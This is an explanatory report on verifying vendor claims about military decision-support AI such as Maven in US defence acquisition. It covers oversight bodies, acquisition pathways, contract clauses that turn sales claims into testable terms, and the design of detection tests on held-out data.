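# How Vendor Claims About Decision-Support AI Are Verified in Defence Acquisition

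## What defence forces buy, what sellers promise and who checks

Decision-support AI is software that detects, ranks, summarises or recommends, while a person makes the decision. Armed forces use it to find possible targets in drone and satellite imagery, merge intelligence from many sources and propose courses of action. Companies that sell it make claims about its accuracy, its speed and the number of staff it saves. Verifying such a claim means finding out, with evidence the seller does not control, whether it holds for the units that will use the software. In the United States, where most of the public evidence comes from, this job is shared by the team that buys the system, test engineers, independent operational testers and, later, auditors. Their powers differ, and how the Pentagon buys a system largely determines which of them are involved before troops start using it.

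An executive order of September 2025 gave the Department of Defense a secondary title, "Department of War", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Only Congress can change the legal name, so both appear in official papers. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump had ordered agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, notes that the order marks no technical milestone and leaves existing AI regulations unchanged. Papers from before November 2026 call the office the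 CDAO.

### Maven, layer by layer

Maven is the best-documented system of this kind. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than anyone could watch. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, testified to a House subcommittee that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days searching the feeds for small anomalies (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, stepped in shortly afterwards, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS.

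Around 2022 the Pentagon divided the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the military and the intelligence services, took over the detection models. The CDAO paid for licences for the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built interface that commands use. "Maven" can therefore mean either the NGA programme or the interface, and evidence about one does not support claims about the other.

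In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System interface a programme of record (an approved programme with its own line in the defence budget) by the end of September. He wrote that the step would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Several commands were already using the software in real conflicts when he gave the order.

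Decision-support AI uses three layers of software, and each can fail in a different way. The bottom layer consists of detection models, which are computer-vision programs that learn from labelled examples to recognise objects such as vehicles. On the user's screen, a yellow box appears around a possible target in live video, and an analyst then confirms or rejects the label.

A map then combines the detections with other data. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources say the number has grown significantly since. Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Now a user clicks on a detection to turn it into a target, and an algorithm uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can order the strike from the same screen. The ranking depends on the quality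 of the underlying data, and even a perfect detection model would not correct a friendly unit's position that is an hour old.

Language models form the newest layer. Users question them in ordinary language, have them work through uploaded documents, and ask for possible courses of action. A former Maven technology chief at the NGA has said that they can also take in thousands of detections and look for patterns across time. Anthropic's Claude powered these functions until a dispute over limits on military use led the Pentagon to drop the company. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October 2026 that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, plus open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that people building applications pick their own. He also said that the switch had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has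 replaced Anthropic’s AI*). That is also a vendor claim, and it is hard to check, because a commander can learn rather little from a test run with Claude last year about an application that now uses a different model.

Maven has moved from a pilot to wide use. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He attributed the growth partly to the war with Iran. He did not say whether a "user" logs in daily or just has an account, and Stanley's figure in May was still "over 50 thousand". Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that all US combatant commands use it. On 1 October the Marine Corps began offering accounts to authorised staff at every level of its covered commands (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves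 to expand Maven Smart System account access*). NATO allies also use Maven. Poland gave Palantir a $300 million contract for military decision-making software in December 2026 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*), but whether it is buying Maven itself is unconfirmed.

### Four kinds of claim

Sellers make four kinds of claims about decision-support AI: accuracy, speed, manpower saved and better decisions. Officials who have bought the software often make the same claims in public, sometimes more boldly than the company does. Their endorsements are not independent evidence, because they have a purchase to defend.

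Stanley told Congress that advanced AI can sift vast datasets "faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone", but gave no figure. Measuring accuracy would take two figures, recall (the share of real targets that the system detects) and precision (the share of its alerts that are real targets). Suppose a stretch of desert holds 100 armoured vehicles and the software raises 120 alerts, of which 90 are correct. Recall is 90 per cent and precision is 75 per cent. A seller can raise either number, while lowering the other, by changing the confidence score required for an alert, so neither is enough alone. To support Stanley's claim, testers would have to score the software on held-out data (images the vendor has never seen) and have analysts work through the same images under the same time limit. They would also have to state the sensors, terrain, weather, targets and enemy behaviour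 for which the result is meant to hold.

**Speed.** Sankar said on American television that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Officials have given various other figures. Stanley, for example, testified that Maven compresses targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and cuts the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East "from weeks to hours". Both may be true, since they seem to describe different parts of the process, but neither has a defined start and end point, and a speed claim can't be tested without them. The clock could start when a sensor records a vehicle or when an analyst opens the file, and it could stop at the recommendation or after a lawyer and a commander have reviewed it. Once those points are fixed, testers can time similar staffs on the same task with and without the software.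 They also have to count errors, because the easiest way to save time is to skip the review.

Sankar's example is also a claim about saving manpower. If his 50 planners worked forty-hour weeks, they spent 4,000 hours on a job that now takes four, a thousandfold saving. Nobody has published the tasks behind either number. A comparison from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024, is better grounded because the unit and the exercises can be identified. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Still, the assessment compares an exercise with a war, and some of the work may have moved to people outside the cell. A fair comparison would count the people who label images, the contractor's engineers who sit with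 the unit, and analysts at other headquarters whose output arrives over the network. It would also hold the workload and the quality of the result constant.

**Better decisions.** This is the vaguest promise and probably the most attractive one. *The NGA Maven Program*, a brochure from Everforth ECS, the company that integrates AI for the NGA, advertises "decision advantage on the battlefield". Stanley's version at a conference was "making better decisions faster". Strike counts, including the 13,000 targets that officials cite from the Iran operation, do not show whether decisions improved, because they would be the same if a tenth of the targets had been wrong. Testing the promise would require trials in which comparable staffs face the same scenario with and without the software, and judges score their choices against facts fixed in advance. Some of the software's recommendations should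 be deliberately wrong so that testers can detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The more valuable a claim is to a commander, the harder it is to collect evidence for it. A laboratory with good images can test a detection rate in weeks, but testing a claim about decisions requires a credible scenario and a lot of time from trained staffs.

### Who checks

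The **programme office**, the government team that buys the system and answers for its cost, schedule and performance, is the first to check it. It normally reports up a chain of acquisition officials. Maven's office is in the former CDAO, which has reported to the under secretary of defense for research and engineering since August 2025. The programme office has more power to stop a system than any later checker because, working through a contracting officer, it can refuse a delivery, withhold payment or let a licence lapse. It also has the most reason not to, since a halted programme counts against the people who run it. In November 2026 Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven's office, Vincent reported.

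An "authorising official" must also accept the cyber risk before software may run on military networks. Feinberg's memo moved this duty for Maven from the NGA to the same under secretary who oversees the programme office. This security check does not test whether Maven's detections are correct.

**Developmental testers** check for the programme office whether a system meets its specification while it is still in development. Government engineers and test ranges do much of this testing, and the contractor does some. The results go to the programme office, which decides what to do about them. The testers cannot halt anything, so their influence comes from the record they leave. That record depends on the specification. If the contract contains no recall figure, for example, they have none to test against.

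**Operational test agencies**, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, belong to individual services. In operational testing, typical users try the system in realistic conditions, and testers independent of the programme office judge whether it works for its mission. A system can meet its full specification in developmental testing and still fail operational testing, for instance because tired staff ignore its alerts. The agencies report to their service's leadership, outside the chain that buys the equipment. They can report that a system is not effective, but others decide whether to field it.

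The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (**DOT&E**) oversees this testing across the Pentagon. Congress created it in 1983 after complaints that the services evaluated their own purchases. The director is appointed by the president, confirmed by the Senate, and reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. For a major programme, the director must approve the operational test plan before the test begins, and the programme may not move beyond low-rate production until the test is complete and the director has reported on it. The Pentagon may then go ahead even if the report is damning. Since the cuts of 2025, the office has had fewer people to write these reports.

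The same law bars a contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of a major programme unless they would help run the system in combat. The exception matters for software like Maven, which a Marine Corps message describes as "government-owned, contractor-operated".

**GAO**, the Government Accountability Office, audits the executive branch for Congress, usually after spending has begun. It cannot cancel a programme or order a test, though Congress can act on its findings by cutting funds. In April 2025, for example, GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding its wider effort to connect sensors and commanders, which now centres on Maven. GAO can directly delay a contract only through a bid protest, which does not depend on how well the system works. When a losing bidder files a timely protest against an ordinary contract award, the agency must normally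 hold off while GAO decides, which can take up to 100 days.

**Inspectors general** work inside the departments they audit. The Defense Department's inspector general reports to the secretary and to Congress, can demand documents, and can refer suspected fraud to prosecutors. The NGA has its own inspector general. Inspectors general make recommendations and publish reports but do not halt programmes. The secretary may block a Defense Department audit that touches sensitive operations or intelligence, but must tell Congress.

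### Four ways of buying

A **major programme** is the traditional route for purchases above a spending threshold that Congress sets. It passes through formal decision points, with written requirements at the start, developmental testing along the way, and operational testing before full production. DOT&E's gate is part of this route. The route suits ships and aircraft, which take years to go from design to production in quantity, but it suits software badly because a company can distribute unlimited copies on the day the software is finished and may rewrite it the next month.

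The **middle tier**, which Congress set up in 2015, drops some of that process to save time. A rapid prototyping programme has five years to demonstrate a prototype that troops could field. A rapid fielding programme must start producing already proven technology within six months and finish fielding it within five years. Programmes on this route fall outside the legal definition of a major programme whatever they cost, so the bar on full production does not apply to them automatically. DOT&E can still choose to oversee one.

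A 2019 law created the **software pathway**. Within a year of first committing funds, a programme must show that its software is fit for operational use, and it must then deliver improvements at least once a year. Users regularly assess whether the software is worth its cost. Programmes on this pathway are also exempt from being classed as major programmes. The pathway relies on frequent, largely automated testing, which is good at catching broken code. Such testing is less useful for checking claims about commanders' judgement, because nobody can run a staff exercise for every release.

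Programmes on the middle tier or the software pathway can use an **other transaction agreement**, which is a form of agreement rather than a programme route. It covers prototypes and follow-on production, and most ordinary procurement rules do not apply to it. If the original award was competitive and the prototype succeeded, the Pentagon can move to production with the same company without a new competition. The buying agency decides whether the prototype succeeded, so the wording that defines success matters more than any test document in the deal. GAO's power to hear protests is also much narrower for these agreements than for ordinary contracts.

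Such agreements are attractive because they are quick to award. Stanley told Congress that his office had cut the time from years to as little as 45 days. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that Maven's light structure let it grow. She also says, in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), that the services had no formalised training for it because it was not a programme of record. Even so, the buying process keeps getting lighter. Stanley has urged companies to use Tradewinds, a Pentagon online marketplace. Defense One reports him saying that a five-minute video there "satisfies the competitive requirement".

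## Writing a sales claim into a contract as something testable

A company that wins a deal with a five-minute video makes its promises in that video. What officials then write into the contract determines whether the Pentagon can hold the company to them.

Under the standard US terms for commercial purchases, as given in the Environmental Protection Agency's *Contract terms and conditions*, the contractor may deliver only items that conform to "the requirements of this contract". The government may inspect or test the items and demand repair or replacement if they do not conform. Suppose a sales team tells a command that its software finds 95 per cent of missile launchers, but the contract asks only for "an AI-enabled object detection capability". If the software finds 60 per cent, it still meets that description, and the government probably owes the full price even if testing reveals the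 shortfall. American courts generally do not let a buyer add earlier promises to a written contract that both sides meant to be complete.

The buyer has only weak fallbacks. According to SamSearch's *12.404 Warranties*, an unofficial guide to the federal rules, commercial purchases come with an implied warranty that the product is reasonably fit for its ordinary purpose and of at least average quality. Nobody has settled what average quality means for a launcher detector. An express warranty, such as a promised detection rate, counts only if the parties write it into the contract. A fraud case would require proof that the seller knew the figure was false, but a seller who tested on easy images may believe the figure.

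Competitions with scored bids offer better protection. Under a source-selection rule headed *Integrating Proposal into the Contract*, the final contract must include any performance above the minimum that earned the winner credit in the scoring. A bidder who gained points for 95 per cent must therefore commit to 95 per cent in the contract. The rule does not cover claims that the evaluators did not score.

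### Maven's first contracts

Maven started out with this problem. The best account is in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO-26-107859, April 2026). It covers 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government. It draws on 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and on interviews with the officials responsible. Four of the 13 were defence purchases: the NGA's Maven programme, an Air Force chatbot, the Army's Project Linchpin (shared infrastructure for building and testing models) and Cyclops, a targeting aid for a planned Army combat vehicle. GAO picked the sample for variety, so the sample can't show how common a problem is among the Pentagon's 200-odd AI activities.

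NGA officials told the auditors that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. Developers worked in short cycles with weekly deliverables. The officials said they could not hold vendors to those deliverables because the contracts lacked clear requirements. They have since added metrics and model performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

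Maven officials also reported giving relatively small contracts to several AI vendors and testing the products before making larger purchases. This lets the buyer compare rivals on the same task and drop a product before spending much on it. The Department of Veterans Affairs bought software to search veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, then retired it in January 2023, before production, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. Officials did not record any lessons from it, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

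The officials' admission of Maven's early failure is credible, since they gain nothing by making it. It is harder to judge whether the repair worked, because GAO published neither the new metrics nor any results from before and after. The evidence shows that Maven's buyers now ask for measurable performance, but not whether they get it. GAO's review was the second official look at Maven's contracts, after an inspector general's report in 2022.

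### The documents that carry a claim

A claim has to pass through several documents before anyone can enforce it. The first is the requirement, in which the future users state what they need. For example, they might need to find missile launchers in satellite images soon enough for an analyst to confirm each one before it drives away. Users should write the requirement before they see a product, because otherwise it tends to describe that product. They also need technical help. Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that they struggled to set criteria for choosing between bidders because they had too few experts.

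The performance work statement states the need as results that the contractor must deliver, and leaves the method to the contractor. A traditional statement of work lists tasks instead, such as labelling 10,000 images a month. A contractor can finish every task and still deliver a model that misses half the launchers. In its 2025 memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, usually cited as M-25-22, the White House budget office, OMB, strongly encouraged agencies to buy AI by results.

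The next step is a quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets out who in the government measures the contractor's work, how often, on what data and against which standard. OMB recommends such plans partly because a buyer often cannot define good metrics before it has talked to the market, and the two sides can negotiate the plan. The plan is of little use without staff to carry it out, and OMB warns that government staff should expect a more active role in monitoring when one is used.

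Acceptance criteria determine when the government takes delivery and owes payment. Before acceptance it can refuse the product, but afterwards it has to dispute any failure with the vendor. The moment of acceptance is easy to identify for a truck, but most of the AI contracts that GAO reviewed were for services, in which the vendor keeps supplying outputs and changing the software. Accepting one version in March is weak evidence that the version troops use in June meets the criteria, so the criteria have to apply to each release.

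Checking a vendor's claim against the contract depends on data and test rights, which are easy to forget because nobody notices they are missing until they are needed. Two AI purchases by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in GAO's sample show the consequences. Officials used an existing contract to save time when buying a tool that helped communities plan for disasters, but the contract's terms did not let them require the vendor to test after the award. They bought another tool, which assessed damage from aerial images, without obtaining certain data rights at the start, so they could not share the model's outputs with federal and state partners. The NGA held a two-day summit of lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers on data rights for Maven, but officials said afterwards that they still needed more training.

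Test rights can also conflict with a vendor's standard licence. GSA has partly addressed this for language models with a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 and overrides any conflicting terms of service (law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). The clause is mainly meant to protect government data. A draft from early 2026 also reserved a government right to benchmark the systems for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time without revealing its methods (Subject to Inquiry, *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements*, 2026). Those benchmarks would not measure performance on a military task, such as how many launchers a model misses.

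### What speed costs in testable terms

GAO distinguishes between purchases that an agency directs and purchases that a vendor drives. In an agency-directed purchase, officials define a need, plan the purchase and write AI terms to fit it. This takes time, and the technology may change before they finish. In a vendor-driven purchase, a company offers a capability that nobody had specified. GSA, for instance, bought software for tracking building maintenance and got a chatbot that the vendor offered as an extra. The agency gets upgrades sooner this way, but GAO warns that without AI terms in the contract, the agency also runs a greater risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability.

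Users of Maven, a decision-support system, can already choose among language models from several companies, and each new model is partly a vendor-driven purchase, even when the original contract came from a careful requirement. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the CDAO to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release and to make this "a primary procurement criterion", according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer. The order makes purchasing more vendor-driven, because a vendor can meet that criterion without showing that the newer model is better at the military task.

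The choice of legal instrument involves a similar trade-off. Ordinary contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's procurement rules. Senior Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that these contracts can take two years to award, by which time agencies are no longer buying innovation. Other transaction agreements avoid that wait and appeal to companies that dislike the government's rules on accounting and intellectual property. But they lack the regulation's default clauses, so officials must decide which protections to include, and GAO has found that they carry a risk of less accountability and transparency. If an official forgets a test clause, an ordinary commercial contract still gives the government the standard right to inspect, while an other transaction agreement may give it no such right.

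The Pentagon has used such agreements for some of its most prominent AI purchases. In July 2025 it signed four, each worth up to $200 million. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Because the sums are ceilings, the Pentagon can stop paying a firm whose product disappoints. That decision will be easier to justify if the agreement specified in advance what would count as inadequate performance.

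But other transaction agreements can be specific. In September 2026, the CDAO signed one that bases payment on a sales claim. It is worth up to $100 million in its first year and went to Red Cell Partners, which builds and funds start-ups. According to *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model* (Vincent, 2026), Red Cell pays all the upfront costs, and its companies earn a share of the savings only if they can prove they saved the department money. The firm's hypothetical example is an "audit agent" that lets the Air Force cancel expensive consulting contracts.

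This is a good way to handle sellers' manpower claims, and it works best where a reliable baseline exists. The price of a cancelled contract is known, but Palantir's claim about strike planners has no such baseline, so the Pentagon would have to log the hours its staffs spend now before it could pay by results. The scheme also rewards the cancellation regardless of how well the replacement performs, so a vendor whose audit agent missed more errors than the consultants did would still earn its share. OMB's memorandum covers both problems by requiring agencies to consider, before using incentives, whether the metrics match the outcome they want and whether they can measure the baseline.

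### OMB's testing rules and the systems they leave out

OMB memorandum M-25-22 contains much of what a careful buyer of decision-support AI would want. Agencies evaluating proposals "must, to the greatest extent practicable," test the products offered. GAO's summary lists this testing among the practices OMB encourages, but the memorandum's wording is stronger than encouragement, even with the qualifier.

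The terms that OMB requires in the contract itself are more specific:

- The agency must be able to monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months.
- For independent evaluations, the agency must use data that it has defined. The vendor should have no access to the data, which should resemble what the system will meet in use as closely as possible.
- The vendor must give the agency the access and time to complete an evaluation. If the vendor runs the tests instead, the agency must watch closely and get results detailed enough to reproduce, where practicable.
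- The contract must describe the vendor's own test procedures, and it must not stop officials from sharing the results inside the agency.

OMB asks for less on updates. It only encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to go back to the old version if the new one fails.

The rules cover solicitations issued from about the end of September 2025, but not AI that an agency acquires as a component of a national security system. NIST's *national security system* reproduces the legal definition, which covers any information system whose use involves intelligence activities, the command and control of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. It also covers systems critical to military missions, except for routine administrative ones such as payroll. The memorandum separately exempts the intelligence agencies, including the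 NGA. Maven's detection models are therefore outside the rules on both grounds. The Maven Smart System, a tool for ordering strikes, also fits the definition of a national security system.

So M-25-22 does not bind the purchases this report is mostly about. It does cover some of the Pentagon's office software, which means a tool for sorting personnel files faces a firmer White House rule on testing before purchase than a tool for ranking targets. GAO still compared the difficulties Maven's buyers faced against OMB's guidance and found that they matched. A programme office can copy the memo's terms, and those on testing and access would suit it well.

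A 2024 Pentagon manual from DOT&E, DoDM 5000.101, requires government test data to be "independent of the contractor’s training data", Courtney reports. But the manual applies to testers, so a company has to hand over a working copy of its model, or say which images it trained on, only if a contracting officer has put those duties in the contract. Courtney also finds no joint standard for how much evidence is enough. Each service sets its own sample sizes and statistical methods, and a result that satisfies the Air Force has no formal standing with the Navy.

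Standard contract language would help buyers turn sales claims into testable terms, but the Pentagon has been slow to produce it. In 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, as Airforce Technology reported. A June 2022 Pentagon plan had called for a toolkit with standard clauses on testing, performance monitoring and data rights, but the toolkit was still in development in September 2025. In 2026 GAO recommended that the Pentagon require its officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including good clauses, and the department agreed.

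The Pentagon can produce contract language quickly when the White House wants it. On 20 October 2026 its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent out templates for requiring vendors of language models to document that their products are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The templates cover the solicitation and the performance work statement, and compliance with the underlying White House directives is mandatory. A template for detection performance could cover the same documents. Congress may yet force the Pentagon to act. The defence act for fiscal 2026 ordered it to set up a team to write standards for model performance and testing procedures. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that a Senate bill from October would add reporting requirements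 for large AI contractors, although its guidance for them would be voluntary.

### From "95% accuracy" to a clause

A vendor might claim that its product "detects missile launchers with 95% accuracy". Accuracy usually means the share of all judgements that are correct, which is a poor measure for rare objects. If a satellite image is divided into 10,000 squares and 100 of them contain a launcher, a program that never raises an alert is right about 9,900 squares, so it is 99% accurate but useless. A program that is right about 95% of the squares with launchers and 95% of those without finds 95 launchers but raises 495 false alerts, so about five in six of its alerts are wrong. The seller of either program could truthfully advertise at least 95% accuracy.

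The table shows how a programme office might rewrite the claim. The figures are invented for illustration, and a real office would take its own from its users' requirement.

| Term | Example wording | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | Mobile missile launchers of the models listed in an annex; fuel trucks, cranes and decoys count as non-targets | Credit for finding any large vehicle |
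| Sensor | Visible-light satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimetres, from the unit's usual supplier | Tests on sharper images than the unit receives |
| Operating conditions | Daylight, less than 20 per cent cloud, desert and farmland, launchers in the open or partly under netting; the minimum applies to each terrain separately | Easy desert scenes that mask poor results in farmland |
| Metric | Recall, counted per launcher, and false alerts per 1,000 square kilometres searched | One good figure that hides a bad one |
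| Alert threshold | A single confidence score, which the vendor declares before the test and ships as the default setting | A low threshold for the recall test and a high one for the false-alert test |
| Minimum value | Recall of at least 90 per cent, shown with 95 per cent confidence, and at most two false alerts per 1,000 square kilometres | A pass by luck on a few images |
| Test data | The government collects, labels and owns the images; the vendor never sees them | Training on the test |
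| Retesting | Each new version takes the same test before it reaches users; the old version stays in service until the new one passes | An update that undoes what the government paid for |

The metric row uses false alerts per area instead of precision because precision depends on how many launchers are present. The same software, with the same rate of false alerts, will have much lower precision in a region with ten launchers than in one with a hundred. If the contract used precision, a vendor could pass or fail because of how many launchers the enemy had deployed.

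The contract minimum should be somewhat below the seller's claim, at a level the users can live with, and the test should be large enough to tell the two apart. In the example, the seller promised 95 per cent and the minimum is 90. With 300 launchers in the test for one terrain, the software would have to find at least 279 to pass. Software with a true recall below 90 per cent would pass less than one time in twenty, while software that really finds 95 per cent would pass about nineteen times in twenty. If the clause required proof of 95 per cent with the same confidence, the software would have to find at least 292, and a product that really finds 95 per cent would nearly always fail. Sensible sellers would refuse to sign, or charge heavily for the risk.

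Operating conditions cause the most trouble in practice because they are easy to write too narrowly or leave out. FEMA officials found that their image model struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling, and they expected errors on images from regions outside its training data. They did not document what they had told the vendor, and FEMA later kept the vendor on for another 12 months. If the contract had specified regions and building types, those observations would have been test results. Stating the conditions also lets a commander see what the test did not cover. A test under the example clause would not show how the model performs on snow, night or radar images, so a unit that moves to the Arctic should ask for a new one.

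Vendors have reasonable objections to such a clause. They can't price a test they know nothing about, so the government should give them a sample of similar images and the rules its analysts use for labelling. A rigid clause can also hold the contractor to an outdated test, because an enemy will paint, cover and replace its launchers. The government can mostly solve this by keeping the target list and test conditions in an annex that it may amend for an agreed fee. The clause also burdens the government, since somebody must find and label several hundred launchers in images that no vendor has used. That is a lot of work for one claim about one type of target, but every rival bidder and every later version of the system can take the same test as long as the test images stay secret.

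The clause also needs a consequence for failure. The usual options are to withhold payment until the software passes, require the vendor to fix it at its own expense, or end the licence. An office that already depends on the product will hesitate to end the licence, which is a good reason to run the first test during the small-contract stage, when two or three vendors are still competing.

Retesting is the contract term most likely to be dropped, because it delays each update. Hegseth's order set a 30-day target for new models and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, presumably including DoDM 5000.101. A contract clause is more durable because it binds the vendor whatever happens to the manual, although the government can still choose not to enforce it. The 30-day target leaves time for a test. Once the images are collected and labelled,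 running a new detection model on them should take days, whereas the security approval that each service requires routinely takes three to six months, according to Courtney. GSA already retests commercial language models for its own chatbot platform, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

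## Measuring detection accuracy on data the vendor has not seen

Assembling the images for a detection test takes far longer than running the software on them, and most mistakes that spoil a test happen during assembly. Testers have to decide which targets the test should represent, label images of them, keep the images from the vendor, fix the alert threshold, run the software, score it and work out how much of the score could be luck. The missile-launcher clause from the contract example, with its invented limits of 90 per cent recall and two false alerts per 1,000 square kilometres, can illustrate all of these steps.

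### Which launchers the test stands for

A score applies only to the population the testers sampled. In the example, that population is every launcher that fits the contract's target list and operating conditions, including those partly under netting. If most real launchers are under netting but most test launchers are in the open, the recall figure will be too high even if the testers do everything else carefully.

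When testers use images from an existing intelligence archive, recall measures only the share of analyst-found launchers that the software also finds. Those launchers tend to be the ones that were easy to see. If nobody noticed a launcher under a net, the archive has no record of it, and the test cannot count it as a miss. Testers can partly correct for this by adding images where they know from another source what is present, such as photographs of their own vehicles parked at surveyed positions.

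Test sets also need images of ground without launchers. A set of only launcher images can measure recall, but it gives almost no information about false alerts. Images of empty desert are not much better, since hardly anything there resembles a launcher. Images without launchers are more useful when they contain fuel trucks, cranes and scrapyards about as often as the unit will encounter them.

### Who draws the boxes

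Someone must then draw a box around every launcher and record its type. The software is scored against these labels, so the vendor should have no part in making them. Suppose the images contain 110 launchers, ten of them badly obscured. A vendor's labellers might leave out those ten in good faith because they could not be sure of them. If the software finds 95 of the 100 labelled launchers and two of the other ten, its recall is 95 per cent on the vendor's labels but 88 per cent on a complete set, which is below the contract minimum.

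Government labellers can produce the same error if they start from the software's own output. Correcting a model's boxes is quicker than drawing new ones, but it encourages automation bias, and people rarely look for launchers the model missed. It is safer for two analysts to label each image separately, without the model's output, and for a third to settle their disagreements. The rate of disagreement is also worth reporting, because if experts disagree about four launchers in every hundred, the test cannot reliably distinguish a product with 97 per cent recall from one with 99 per cent.

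Labelling on this scale is expensive. The NGA's planned Sequoia contract, which would pay for people to label images by hand to train vision models, is worth up to $708 million over seven years, according to Defense Daily's *NGA Releases RFP For $708 Million Data Labeling Effort*. Federal News Network (2024) reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, expected it to be the largest labelling effort in the US government. The agency also wants to convert more of its analysts' routine records of what they see into labels, according to its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

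Analysts' observations are a sensible source of plentiful training data but, like the archive, a weaker source of test data. A model trained on them and then scored against them can do very well while missing whatever analysts miss. At least some of the test labels should come from another source.

### Keeping the images from the vendor

Training a model on the test images produces a high but meaningless score. Few vendors would do this deliberately, but training on near-duplicates has much the same effect. Suppose a drone video archive contains 20 frames of each of 50 vehicles. If an engineer shuffles the 1,000 frames and sets aside a random fifth for testing, practically every vehicle in the test set will also appear in the training set, on the same road with the same shadow. The model can pass by recognising those 50 vehicles. The engineer should instead set aside all the frames of some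 vehicles, and preferably all the frames from some places and dates.

To keep test images separate from training images, testers need to know what the vendor trained on. Commercial satellite companies sell their pictures to many customers, so the vendor may have bought the same scene that the government chose for the test. If the contract doesn't require the vendor to list its training images, testers can use pictures taken after the vendor delivered the model, since the model cannot have been trained on them. The vendor may still have older pictures of the same site, so the new images should come from several places, including some that commercial customers rarely photograph.

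Scores can also reveal information about the test images. A vendor that learns after each attempt which launchers its product missed can fix those cases and little else. Even without such feedback, repeated attempts weaken the test. A product that deserves to fail, but has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, would have a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. Real attempts on the same images are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of passing. Testers can limit these problems by recording every attempt, giving the vendor only overall results, and replacing some of the images each year.

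The test set stays secret only if the government has a working copy of the model and runs the test on its own computers. If the vendor hosts the model and the government sends images to it, the vendor has seen them.

Some models can now be trained too quickly for any central test to keep up. *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025) describes an NGA kit called GAMBLER with which troops can train a new detection model in the field in hours or days instead of months. The NGA has taken it to several Army and Marine exercises. No government laboratory will have a labelled test set for a vehicle that a brigade first saw a day or two earlier. The brigade can still hold out some of its own data, for example by training on one day's drone flights and testing on the next day's flights over a different village. The result is weak evidence of how the model will do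 next month or in another country, but it would expose a model that had only memorised its training images.

### Fixing the threshold before the run

A seller can trade false alerts against recall by moving the alert threshold, the lowest confidence score that triggers an alert. The table shows hypothetical results for one product searching 10,000 square kilometres that contain 300 launchers.

| Alert threshold | Launchers found | Recall | False alerts per 1,000 sq km |
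|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 288 | 96% | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 273 | 91% | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 246 | 82% | 0.8 |

The product reached 96 per cent recall at one setting and fewer than one false alert per 1,000 square kilometres at another, so a salesman could truthfully quote both figures even though no setting achieved both. The example contract requires the product to find at least 279 launchers with no more than two false alerts per 1,000 square kilometres, and none of the three settings meets both requirements.

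With a slightly better product, someone could try a hundred settings after the test and find one that just passes. That result would depend partly on the particular images in the set and would probably not repeat on the next set. The example contract therefore requires the vendor to declare its threshold before the test, and the vendor can use practice images to choose it. A new version needs a new threshold because a score of 0.5 does not mean the same thing in both versions.

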